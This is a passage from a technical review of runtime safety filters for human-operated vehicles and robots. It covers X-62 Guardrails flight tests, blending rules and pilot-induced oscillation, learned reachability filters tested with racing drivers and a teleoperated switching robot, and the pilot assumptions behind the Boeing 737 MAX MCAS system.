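The backup on the X-62 was a level 180-degree turn towards whichever side made the turn shorter. Turning takes the aircraft away from the fence, and holding altitude keeps it between the floor and the ceiling. The radius of the turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence therefore gets 2.4 kilometres closer, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn, before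 it is parallel to the fence. A 75-degree bank reduces the radius to 1.1 kilometres but requires a load factor of 3.9 g.

Singletary and colleagues tuned the turn using simulations and pilots' comments on how it felt. They published a controller that could give similar results, but not the exact one.

### The blending rule

To use the new barrier in the usual search for the nearest safe command, the software would have to calculate how the whole simulated path changes with each of the eight state variables. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, say this requires solving 72 equations at every time step, compared with 8 for the simulated path alone. They add that certification requirements may rule out methods that solve a large optimisation problem in flight.

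Guardrails replaces the search with a weighted average:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The weight λ runs from almost 0, where the pilot has practically full control, to 1, where the backup does. The constant β sets how near the edge the backup gains influence. The last column below uses invented figures, with a pilot who pushes forward and asks for 0.2 g while the backup asks for 2 g:

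| Margin h | λ | Load factor the aircraft is told to fly |
|---|---|---|
| 3/β | 0.05 | 0.29 g |
| 1/β | 0.37 | 0.86 g |
| 0.5/β | 0.61 | 1.29 g |
| 0 | 1 | 2 g |

λ depends only on the margin and not on what the pilot is asking for. A pilot at 0.5/β who wants to turn away from the limit still gets only 39 per cent of the weight at first, until the margin grows. A filter that searches for the nearest safe command would pass the same request through unchanged.

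The blend provably keeps the aircraft in the safe set. To leave, the aircraft would have to cross the set's edge, where h = 0. There λ = 1, so the aircraft flies the pure backup, which keeps it inside. The blend also stays within the control limits, because an average of two permitted commands is permitted.

The proof assumes nothing about the pilot's commands except that they stay within the permitted range. It also assumes that the aircraft starts inside the safe set and behaves as the model predicts. Singletary and colleagues treat the X-62 as a point and assume its nose is always aligned with its flight path. In their model, roll rate and load factor approach their commanded values smoothly, with a simple lag. The model ignores wind and does not predict changes in speed.

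The last simplification matters because, as Singletary and colleagues mention, the aircraft lost speed rapidly during some tests. A wing's maximum lift falls as it slows, so an aircraft that has slowed too much cannot hold a steep level turn, and the simulation would then rely on a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft cannot fly. They suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. They also defend simple models in general, because filters designed with even simpler ones have worked on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots.

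### Pilots attack the limits

The researchers had earlier tried the method on small drones. In one test, a drone flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour stopped before reaching a virtual fence. An AI program can fly the X-62, but a person flew it for these tests. Guardrails received the pilot's requests for load factor and roll rate and sent adjusted values to the aircraft's control system.

Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points succeeded, including one in which the aircraft slightly exceeded its limit. That test, the simplest, limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled back hard on the stick. It involved no blending, because in the model the load factor approaches the commanded value without passing it, so cutting off any command above 4 g is enough. The measured load factor still went over the limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues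 attribute this to the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, which behave in a more complicated way than the model. They could have allowed for this by setting the limit slightly lower or using a better model of the actuators.

In the altitude test, the aircraft started just under 21,000 feet, between the floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor, but the aircraft never left this range. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from the ceiling, λ quickly fell towards zero.

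In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails began to bank the aircraft, turning it until it flew parallel to the fence. For the next 25 seconds or so, the pilot tried to roll aggressively towards the fence, but the aircraft hardly responded. λ was close to 1 during this time, so the pilot had almost no control.

The other tests combined limits. In one, the pilot flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down, to reach the fence and the floor at the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g to keep it above the floor. The test ended when the pilot overrode the system.

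In a test with all three kinds of limit, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to fly along the fence while the pilot tried to roll the other way. The pilot then flew away from the fence, regained full control, and turned hard toward it again with the nose down. As the aircraft reached the floor, the pilot pulled up sharply. Guardrails let the aircraft pull up but limited the command to 4 g. In the longest test that Singletary and colleagues describe, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes.

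Near the floor, Guardrails started to act earlier than it needed to. Singletary and colleagues think a better backup manoeuvre or a different blending function would help. Both suggestions fit the formula. A gentle backup loses more height before it levels off, which lowers h, and a small β gives the backup more weight far from the limit. If 1/β were 500 feet, for example, the backup would already have 5 per cent of the weight at a margin of 1,500 feet. With only 4,000 feet between the floor and the ceiling, the pilot's commands would have more than 95 per cent of the weight only in a band of 1,000 feet.

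Gradual blending also makes false activations harder to count. Auto GCAS either starts a recovery or does not, so its designers could ask pilots whether a recovery came too soon. With Guardrails, someone first has to decide how large λ must be before the blending counts as an intervention.

### The oscillation near the floor

For most of a minute during the altitude test, the aircraft bobbed gently near the floor while the pilot kept commanding it to descend. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to changes in λ. As the aircraft sinks, λ rises and the backup pushes the aircraft up. The margin then grows, λ falls, and the pilot's command takes the aircraft back down.

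Van Wijk and colleagues found the same oscillation in simulations without any person, so a slow human reaction is not necessary to cause it. One simulation closely resembles the wall example. A vehicle can accelerate by up to 1 unit in either direction, the primary controller always commands full acceleration towards the boundary, and the backup always commands full acceleration away from it. Under the blending rule, the vehicle stays on the safe side but oscillates at the boundary. In another simulation, an aircraft that kept steering at a geofence also stayed behind it, but its roll angle swung strongly from side to side.

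A person could still make it worse. Singletary and colleagues don't address this problem, which engineers have studied for decades as pilot-induced oscillation. The Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings* quotes a US military definition that covers sustained or uncontrollable oscillations caused by a pilot's efforts to control the aircraft.

### How delay turns corrections into oscillation

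A pilot trying to hold an altitude sees an error, moves the stick, watches the result and corrects again. If a correction comes too late, the aircraft is already returning to the target altitude, and the correction makes it overshoot.

The crossover model describes this loop with two numbers. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) presents it as a model of the pilot and the aircraft together. This makes sense because pilots adapt to the aircraft they are flying, so the combination is more predictable than the person alone. For an error that swings back and forth at frequency ω, the response around the loop is

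ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

where j is the square root of −1. The effective delay τ includes the lags of both the pilot and the aircraft. The crossover frequency ω_c reflects how hard the pilot corrects, and it is the frequency at which the response is exactly as large as the error.

The response at that frequency comes late, and engineers measure this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full swing. Dividing by jω adds 90 degrees of lag, and the delay adds another ωτ radians. If the total reaches 180 degrees, each correction arrives half a swing late and keeps the oscillation going. The phase margin is the additional lag, in degrees, that would bring the total to 180.

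At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, or one cycle about every 2.1 seconds, an effective delay of 0.3 seconds, for example, adds 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees) of phase lag. With the fixed 90 degrees, the total lag is about 142 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of about 38 degrees. Another 0.1 seconds of delay reduces the margin by about 17 degrees, to 21, and a total delay of about 0.52 seconds eliminates it.

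Delays of this size are realistic. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical for the human's part of the delay. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses a combined delay of 0.3 seconds for a pilot and an aircraft with excellent handling, with about 0.1 seconds of that coming from the aircraft.

The council also compares two aircraft configurations that pilots had tested in flight. One had a delay measure of 0.054 seconds, and pilots gave it scores of 2, 2 and 3 on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The other had a delay measure of 0.19 seconds. Pilots scored it 8, 10 and 8 and experienced several pilot-induced oscillations.

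Delay can also appear suddenly. Control surfaces have a maximum speed, and they lag behind the stick when a pilot demands faster movement. In the council's worked example, a pilot who is already making tight corrections moves the stick 10 to 20 per cent further. The surfaces reach their maximum speed, which has the same effect as another 0.12 seconds of delay and reduces the phase margin from 25 degrees to zero.

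A blending filter could disturb this loop in two ways. The time the software takes to read the sensors and run its simulation adds to the delay. The filter also changes how strongly the aircraft responds to the stick. If λ drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the pilot's share of the command doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. A pilot who has been pulling harder to make up for the weak response would suddenly get twice as much movement. The council notes that a pilot making tight corrections can typically tolerate an increase of only about 50 per cent before the loop becomes unstable.

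This does not establish that delay contributed to the oscillation on the X-62. The crossover model is valid only around the crossover frequency and assumes that the person is trying to reduce an error, whereas this pilot was told to push through the floor. Singletary and colleagues could test the effect of delay by repeating the run with a computer holding the pilot's command constant. If the aircraft still oscillated in the same way, the pilot's reactions would not be the cause.

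### Pilot authority and a firm boundary

Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by letting λ rise more sharply near the limit or by using a more forceful backup. They did neither because they gave pilot control a high priority, and either change would have reduced it near the limit.

The two goals conflict at the edge of the safe set, where λ must equal 1 for the proof to hold. If the designers capped λ at 0.9 to leave the pilot at least a tenth of the command, the backup's 2 g in the table above would become 1.82 g at the edge. The aircraft might still stay above the floor, but the proof would no longer guarantee it. During the altitude test, the pilot kept partial control only because the aircraft never quite reached the edge.

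A pilot's remaining control is most valuable when the monitor is wrong or incomplete. Guardrails acts only on the limits its designers have entered, and in these tests those limits did not cover other aircraft. A pilot about to collide with another aircraft would be right to cross a geofence, which is only a line on a map. If the geofence were a firm boundary, the pilot would have to switch the system off first. But a confused pilot could also break a correct limit, as with the Auto GCAS override.

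A better blending rule could make the choice easier. Van Wijk and colleagues calculate the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier inequality at each moment, instead of reading it from a fixed curve. In their simulations, the aircraft flew smoothly along the geofence. The method needs 24 equations at every step, far fewer than the full optimisation. It still applies the same λ to every control, so a pilot who is too close to a fence also loses some control over pitch. They tested the method only in simulation, so the X-62 flights remain the better evidence of how blending behaves with a real aircraft and pilot.

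### What certification would still need

The flights were a hard test of whether the method works on a real aircraft. The simulations ran fast enough on board, and the pilots were trying to defeat the system. But 14 successes in 14 tests show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent. Even that bound assumes that the test points were independent and typical of later use, but they shared one aircraft, one set of software and two weeks of flying. The final Auto GCAS test programme had more than 100 times as many recoveries.

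The X-62 also had older safeguards in place when Guardrails flew on it. The Air Current reports that the aircraft monitors more than 200 limits. When it gets too close to one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. According to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*, a safety pilot is always on board during such tests. These safeguards made it reasonable to fly unproven software with people in the aircraft. To approve Guardrails as the final safeguard, a regulator would need evidence of how it performs with sensor failures, strong winds and heavy loads, and of how often it interferes with ordinary flying.

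The proof would be part of that evidence, but the regulator would still have to check that the software correctly implements the mathematics and that the model is accurate enough for the aircraft. The load-factor test shows why the second check is needed. Independent tests would also help, because Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of safety technology. The Test Pilot School has continued related work. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the school tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but he does not name the software or give results.

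Pilot-induced oscillation would need separate tests. The National Research Council concluded in 1997 that the development processes of the time did not rule out harmful interactions between pilots and aircraft, or ensure that anyone would recognise them. The pilots in the Guardrails tests were trying to break the limits, but in service a pilot would more often be trying to fly precisely near one. Testers could ask pilots to hold an altitude 100 feet above the floor, or to follow another aircraft along a geofence, and then increase the delay in small steps until the handling became unacceptable. Pilots' ratings from these flights would also help designers choose β. So far, however, experiments with racing drivers and robot operators offer more evidence than flight tests on how a filter feels to its user.

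## Safety filters tested with racing drivers and robot teleoperators

Two experiments tested how a safety filter affects the person whose commands it changes, and how much its protection depends on an accurate model of the world. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), people raced cars in a simulator and answered questions about the assistance they received. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an operator used a humanoid robot to work one electrical switch while a filter kept the robot's tool away from the switch beside it.

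Both filters use control barrier functions, so they let the safety margin shrink only gradually. The racing filter estimates its margin with a neural network, while the robot's filter calculates distances on a map built from the robot's camera data.

### Safety as a game against the worst case

The racing filter builds on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the safe set by treating safety as a game between two players. The controller steers away from failure, and the disturbance pushes towards it as hard as the designers' limits allow. The disturbance can represent wind, uneven grip or a second vehicle.

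The value of a state, V, is the smallest safety margin that occurs from then on if both players make their best moves. The safe set consists of all states where V is zero or more.

In the wall example, the margin is the distance d to the wall, and the controller's best move is full braking. The vehicle travels v²/2 units before it stops, so V = d − v²/2. At distance 8 and speed 3, V is 3.5, so the vehicle can stop 3.5 units short of the wall. A tailwind that can push the vehicle forward with up to 0.2 units of acceleration reduces the worst-case deceleration from 1 to 0.8. V then falls to about 2.4, and the highest safe speed at distance 8 drops from 4 to about 3.6.

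The operator is not a player in this game, so the calculation needs no human model, just as in the Simplex architecture.

A computer can find V by working backwards on a grid of states. It starts by giving every state its present margin, g. In each round it then applies this rule:

V_new(state) = min{ g(state), max over controls of min over disturbances of V_old(next state) }

The new value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the controller can guarantee one step later. After 100 rounds, each value covers the next 100 steps.

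The grid soon becomes too large, as with the X-62's eight variables. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used 81 points for each of three variables to model two aircraft avoiding each other, but the same resolution for their 13-variable drone would need more than 10²⁴ points in total. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit of such grids at six variables. Moving an obstacle also changes the answer, so the computer has to start again. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that this is impractical for a working robot.

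### When a neural network replaces the grid

A neural network can estimate V for any state without storing a grid. During training, software samples many states, measures how far the network's estimates violate the backward rule, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The network is fast and can handle many variables, but its estimates are no longer exact.

Overestimating the value is more dangerous than underestimating it, which only causes early braking. When the vehicle is 8 units from the wall and moving at speed 4.2, the true value is about −0.8, so a crash is already certain. If the network overestimates the value by 1, the filter calculates +0.2 and treats the state as safe.

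Givens and colleagues found that a common training method penalises values that are too high and too low equally. They changed the training to favour values that are slightly too low, and proved that an exact solution to their modified problem would never label an unsafe state as safe. A trained network only approximates that solution. To extend the guarantee to the network, engineers would need to know its largest error across all states, which a finite number of checks can only estimate.

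Other researchers test the trained network instead. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, search for states that the network wrongly labels as safe and train it further on them. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, uses a technique called conformal prediction to set the point at which the safe controller takes over, based on test results. This can limit the probability of failure as long as later cases resemble the test cases. New drivers with different habits could break that condition.

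### Racing with and without a filter

Oh and colleagues ran their study in Assetto Corsa, a racing simulator with realistic physics. They treated the simulator as a black box, so their network learned by repeatedly interacting with it rather than from equations for the car. The network scores each command in a given state, which lets the filter compare commands without a separate model of how the car would respond.

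The new filter corrects earlier and more gently than many conventional filters, which correct abruptly at the last moment. Oh and colleagues compared it with a conventional filter and with no assistance in an in-person study of driving close to the limit. They based the comparison on the cars' trajectories and the drivers' ratings.

| Measure | New filter compared with no assistance | New filter compared with a conventional filter |
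|---|---|---|
| Safety | Better | Maintained |
| Sense of agency | Not compromised | Higher |
| Comfort | Not compromised | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

Agency here means the feeling of being in control of the car. The comparison between the two filters is the more informative one because both override drivers. It suggests that the timing and smoothness of a correction affect how people feel about it, as well as the intervention itself.

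However, a filter can change a command so smoothly that the driver does not notice and still feels in control. This is pleasant, but it could hide how often the driver would have gone off the track without the filter, and a driver who misjudges this may take more risks. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow drivers for longer and then test them with the filter switched off.

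### Why more help can feel worse

According to earlier research cited in *Breathe with Me* (2025), more robot assistance can improve performance but often weakens the user's sense of agency.

In a remote-control experiment, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) found that one group of participants preferred no assistance, while the other preferred guidance combined with a barrier-based safety filter. These options provide very different amounts of help, so how assistance interacts with the operator seems to matter as much as the amount. Guidance without the filter got mixed ratings, and operators felt less in control when it departed from what they wanted. The filter alone led to the fewest collisions, but neither group liked it best.

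Operators also need to know what the robot is about to do. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) measured how much the operator's commands and the robot's assistance disagreed. In one scenario, disagreement was higher with assistance that didn't clearly signal the robot's plan than with no assistance. In interviews afterwards, 10 of 12 participants preferred a version that communicated the plan. Twelve people are too few to show how common this preference is, but the result gives designers a reason to display a filter's corrections.

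### From the simulator to real cars

Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar filter in a full-size car on a test track. The driver deliberately tried to steer out of a lane, and the filter intervened just enough to prevent it. Voros and colleagues leave it to other software to decide whether the driver has a good reason to steer out, such as avoiding an obstacle.

In another test, a driver raced around an oval track while a learned filter corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. To check one intervention, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) simulated the car's path under the driver's original commands, and the simulated car left the track. This is evidence that the intervention was needed, but it assumes that the driver would have kept giving the same commands. Without the filter, the driver might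 have noticed the car drifting wide and steered harder.

A filter's guarantee also depends on conditions the driver cannot control. A car can take a bend with a radius of 17 metres at up to about 46 kilometres per hour if the friction coefficient between tyres and road is 1, but only about 33 if it is 0.5. A filter that assumes a coefficient of 1 would permit speeds from which a car on a wet road could not recover.

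Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, give their network the friction coefficient as an input. At each step, their filter tries 129 possible commands and picks the acceptable one closest to the driver's. They had a professional driver deliberately approach the boundary of a test course, and the car stayed inside it in every session.

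Sahin and colleagues measured the margin from the car's centre of gravity and made no allowance for its width, so a car 1.9 metres wide could count as "inside" with almost a metre of bodywork over the line. Even a proof that the margin stayed above zero would not have guaranteed that the whole car stayed inside. They describe their learned safe set as uncertified and present the road tests as empirical evidence.

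### Blocking one switch and allowing the other

Liu and colleagues studied a task in which the robot has to touch electrical switches. Operating these switches can expose workers to shocks and arc flashes, which are bursts of intense heat and light. A remote-controlled robot would let the operator stand further away, but similar switches often sit side by side, and an imprecise movement could hit the wrong one.

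The robot was a Unitree G1 with a rigid tool on its right wrist. Its operator wore a virtual-reality headset and moved the robot's arms by moving their own. Before each set of trials, the robot stood still while a depth camera in its head recorded about 900 images of two switches on a wall. A person then marked the relevant regions of the image, and software fitted flat surfaces to them and turned the surfaces into boxes.

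The operator then selected the left or right switch as the target. The software removed the target's box from the list of forbidden areas and kept the boxes for the other switch and two sections of wall. About 50 times a second, the filter predicted how the next arm command would change the distance between the tool and each remaining box.

The tool had to stay at least 5 centimetres from every box, and the margin beyond that could shrink by no more than 35 per cent per step. The tool could therefore approach a box at up to about 88 centimetres per second when it was 10 centimetres away, and at up to about 18 centimetres per second when it was 6 centimetres away. The filter left safe commands unchanged and replaced unsafe ones with the closest arm movement that met the rules.

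The filter is a latched monitor. If the tool reached the boundary and the operator kept pushing, the arm returned to its starting position and stayed there until the operator recalibrated and restarted it.

### Twelve attempts

One operator made six attempts from each of two standing positions. In each attempt, the operator first tried to work the target switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other switch. On the sixth attempt at each position, the operator swapped the target.

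| Result | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's starting distance from the wrong switch | 28.5 cm | 12.3 cm |
| Target switch operated | 5 of 6 attempts | 5 of 6 attempts |
| Wrong switch operated | 0 | 0 |
| Share of eligible cycles in which the filter changed the command | 8.45% | 26.78% |
| Control cycles that overran 20 milliseconds | 417 | 44 |
| Longest time the filter held the arm still | 8.74 seconds | 61.38 seconds |

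Both failed attempts to operate the target came after the swap, and the operator blamed the limited reach of the single tool. In the first, the filter was not changing the command when the tool came closest to the target.

The shares of modified cycles don't measure how often the operator or the filter made errors. The operator moved towards the wrong switch on purpose in every attempt, and Liu and colleagues think the second position produced more interventions because the tool started closer to the boundary. In two attempts at that position, the arm also returned automatically before the tool reached its closest point to the target. An operator doing real work might count those returns as false activations.

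The 61-second hold began when the tool moved past the edge of the wrong switch's box. The software could no longer calculate a valid direction for keeping the two apart, so it rejected every command. Nothing touched the wrong switch, but the problem could not clear itself while the arm stayed still. The design relied on the operator to end the hold by requesting a manual return.

The timing overruns probably did little harm. Each command is a target position that the filter has already checked, so if an update is late, the arm keeps heading for that position and does not continue past it. Still, the longest cycle in 12 attempts took 36.8 milliseconds, which does not rule out a longer delay, and the safety argument for a runtime monitor needs a limit on that delay.

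### When the map is wrong

On the filter's map, the commanded tool position never came closer than 50.00 millimetres to a forbidden box. The position measured by sensors in the arm's joints came within 49.04 millimetres, probably because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. The 50-millimetre allowance easily covered this error.

Both figures are distances to a box on the map, not to the real switch. If the camera had placed the box 2 centimetres too far away, the true gap would have been 2 centimetres smaller without changing either figure. An independent measurement, such as one from cameras mounted around the room, could detect this error.

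The map also stays fixed after the operator confirms it. If someone moved equipment afterwards, the operator might see the change in the live headset image, but the filter would keep using the old positions. Other faults could affect both the operator and the filter, because the live image and the map come from the same head camera. For example, glare that hid part of a cabinet during the scan could also hide it from the operator. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned predictive models, warns that shared representations and data can cause such joint failures.

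Liu and colleagues tested outdated maps only in simulation, using a different task in which the robot pressed a button with its finger. When they moved the panel 3 centimetres sideways, the robot still pressed the button with the old map. When they rotated the panel by 5 degrees, the robot went through every stage of the task without pressing it. With an updated map, it succeeded in both cases. None of the four runs had forbidden contact.

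In these runs, the outdated map only caused a missed operation, but a different change could cause an accident. If a forbidden switch were 6 centimetres closer to the tool than its box on the map, the filter could let the tool touch the switch while still calculating a gap of more than 5 centimetres.

One remedy is to include perception errors in the worst-case game. *GUARDIAN* (2026) combines reachability with mathematical limits on how much a neural network's output can change when its input varies within a known range. This can cover a noisy image, but only if the real error stays within the range the designers chose.

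The map cannot correct an operator who selects the wrong target. If the control room names the left-hand switch and the operator selects the right-hand one, the filter will allow contact with the right-hand switch and block contact with the left. Liu and colleagues leave identifying the target to the operator and to existing procedures, under which workers check the device's nameplate before touching it.

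### What an approving body would still lack

The racing study provides evidence about how drivers experience different filters in a simulator. Its evidence about crashes on real roads is much weaker, because volunteers who cannot be hurt may take risks they would avoid in a real car. A regulator would want tests with ordinary drivers, unexpected hazards and realistic sensor errors, and enough driving to measure how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily.

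The robot study has a different weakness, which is its small number of trials. Twelve attempts without operating the wrong switch show at best, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 22 per cent. By comparison, *Winning a Won Game* (2026) ran 1,000 simulated races with a learned filter and found that 98.0 per cent were safe (95 per cent confidence interval 96.9 to 98.7 per cent). This estimate is much tighter, but it applies only to simulation.

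Liu and colleagues also had no unfiltered attempts on the real robot for comparison. In their button simulation, all nine runs with the complete filter were safe, compared with five of nine without it. The complete filter specified which part of the hand could touch which part of the target, while the version on the real robot allowed any contact with the selected switch. The simulated commands followed fixed scripts, some of which deliberately provoked errors, so the four unsafe runs do not show how often a human operator would make a mistake.

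The real switches were unpowered, light-duty models, not substation equipment. Before allowing the robot near live equipment, a utility would need to know whether an electric arc or electromagnetic interference could disable the camera, the computer or the arm. It would also need a limit on the map's error, a tested way to get out of long holds, and trials with many operators who did not know when the filter would act.

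## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed reactions of its pilots

The switching robot's filter depended on its operator to end a hold that could not clear on its own. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a similar but more dangerous task. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and Boeing expected them to recognise and stop a false activation. Two crews were unable to do so, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

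The pilots were the primary controller and also the fallback if the system acting on their aircraft had a fault. Boeing's safety assessment therefore included a model of how pilots would react to such a fault, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepted that model.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), Boeing found during early design that the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter this.

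MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail. Pilots adjust this surface to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and moved it back once the angle had fallen below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again 5 seconds later if the measured angle was still too high.

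Boeing intended MCAS as a handling aid, not as envelope protection, but it had the basic parts of a runtime monitor.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the sensor MCAS used on the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018 was faulty. A sensor stuck on a high reading makes MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, because lowering the nose does not bring the false reading below the threshold.

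Boeing had also made each push much larger during development. The original MCAS worked only at higher speeds, could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and needed both a high acceleration reading and a high angle of attack to activate. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The company raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees per activation and removed the acceleration condition.

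The new limit made the pilots' reaction time matter far more. At about 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would have stopped after about 2 seconds under the original limit, however slowly the pilots reacted. Under the new limit, it could move 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over 9 seconds. Pilots who reacted after 4 seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and pilots who took 9 seconds would have to correct nearly all 2.5.

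The limit also applied to each activation separately. If pilots trimmed back only 2 degrees after each push, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, and the next push would increase that to 5 degrees.

### The pilots in the safety assessment

Boeing used a functional hazard assessment, which lists ways a system can fail and grades how bad each would be. For a false MCAS activation, Boeing made four assumptions about the crew, which the NTSB lists:

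- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately re-trim, or change the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions, to relieve the force on the control column.
- They would follow the memorised procedure for the failure.

The relevant procedure was for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the trim motor keeps running when it should not. Pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches that disconnect the motor, and trim by hand. Boeing concluded that crews would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway and follow this procedure. Boeing made such assumptions about flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

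The US House transportation committee's 2020 investigation cited an internal Boeing document that put a typical reaction time at about 4 seconds. The document also recorded that a reaction time of more than 10 seconds had proved catastrophic in a simulator, because the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing therefore had evidence that the outcome depended heavily on how many seconds the crew took to react.

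Boeing also removed a cue in the 737 MAX that experienced 737 pilots might have relied on. In earlier models, pulling back on the column stopped nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. The grade determines how rare a failure has to be, as the usual numerical guidance shows:

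| Class | Highest acceptable rate | In a fleet that flies 1 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 1 every 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 1 every 1,000 years |

The class also affected whether one sensor was enough. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". Under FAA guidance from 1988, a failure condition with a single cause generally cannot meet that standard. (The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) quotes and defends this guidance.) If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, it would have needed a second sensor or some other independent check, however reliable the first sensor was. The assumption that pilots would react promptly led to a lower class, which allowed Boeing to use a single-sensor design that depended on that reaction.

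Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS activation. Pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the force on the column and the dropping nose. After the 2016 change, pilots evaluated the hazard again and Boeing kept its hazard class the same. But the tests did not simulate the sensor fault, so the pilots never experienced the other warnings it would have set off.

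### What the crews faced

An angle-of-attack sensor also supplies data for the stall warning and for corrections to airspeed and altitude. When the left sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610, the stall warning began to shake the captain's control column during take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings were lower on the left side than on the right.

The same aircraft had flown with the same fault on its previous flight, under another crew. The NTSB describes all three flights with a false sensor reading:

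| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Difference between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Warnings | Column shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a general caution alert |
| First automatic push | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Cutout switches | Used after several pushes | Not used | Used after the second push |
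| Outcome | Landed | 189 people died | 157 people died |

On flight 610, the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. MCAS first pushed the nose down after the crew had retracted the flaps. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS began pushing it down again about 5 seconds after they finished. They then extended the flaps for almost 2 minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew countered every push but did not fully cancel the last few.

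This crew responded as Boeing had predicted in its third assumption. They re-trimmed each time, which stopped the movement and briefly made the aircraft easier to hold, but the faulty reading remained and MCAS started again. A stabiliser that stops for several seconds and responds to the trim switches does not look much like a continuous runaway. Boeing had also not told pilots about MCAS, which was the most useful information the crew could have had. The KNKT summary calls the system "undisclosed".

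The previous crew's actions are the best evidence for Boeing's assumptions. The crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain set the switches to cutout. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor off again. They worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They found the right procedure, but only after several activations, whereas Boeing had assumed an immediate response.

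The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash and four months before Flight 302. In it, the agency described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight.

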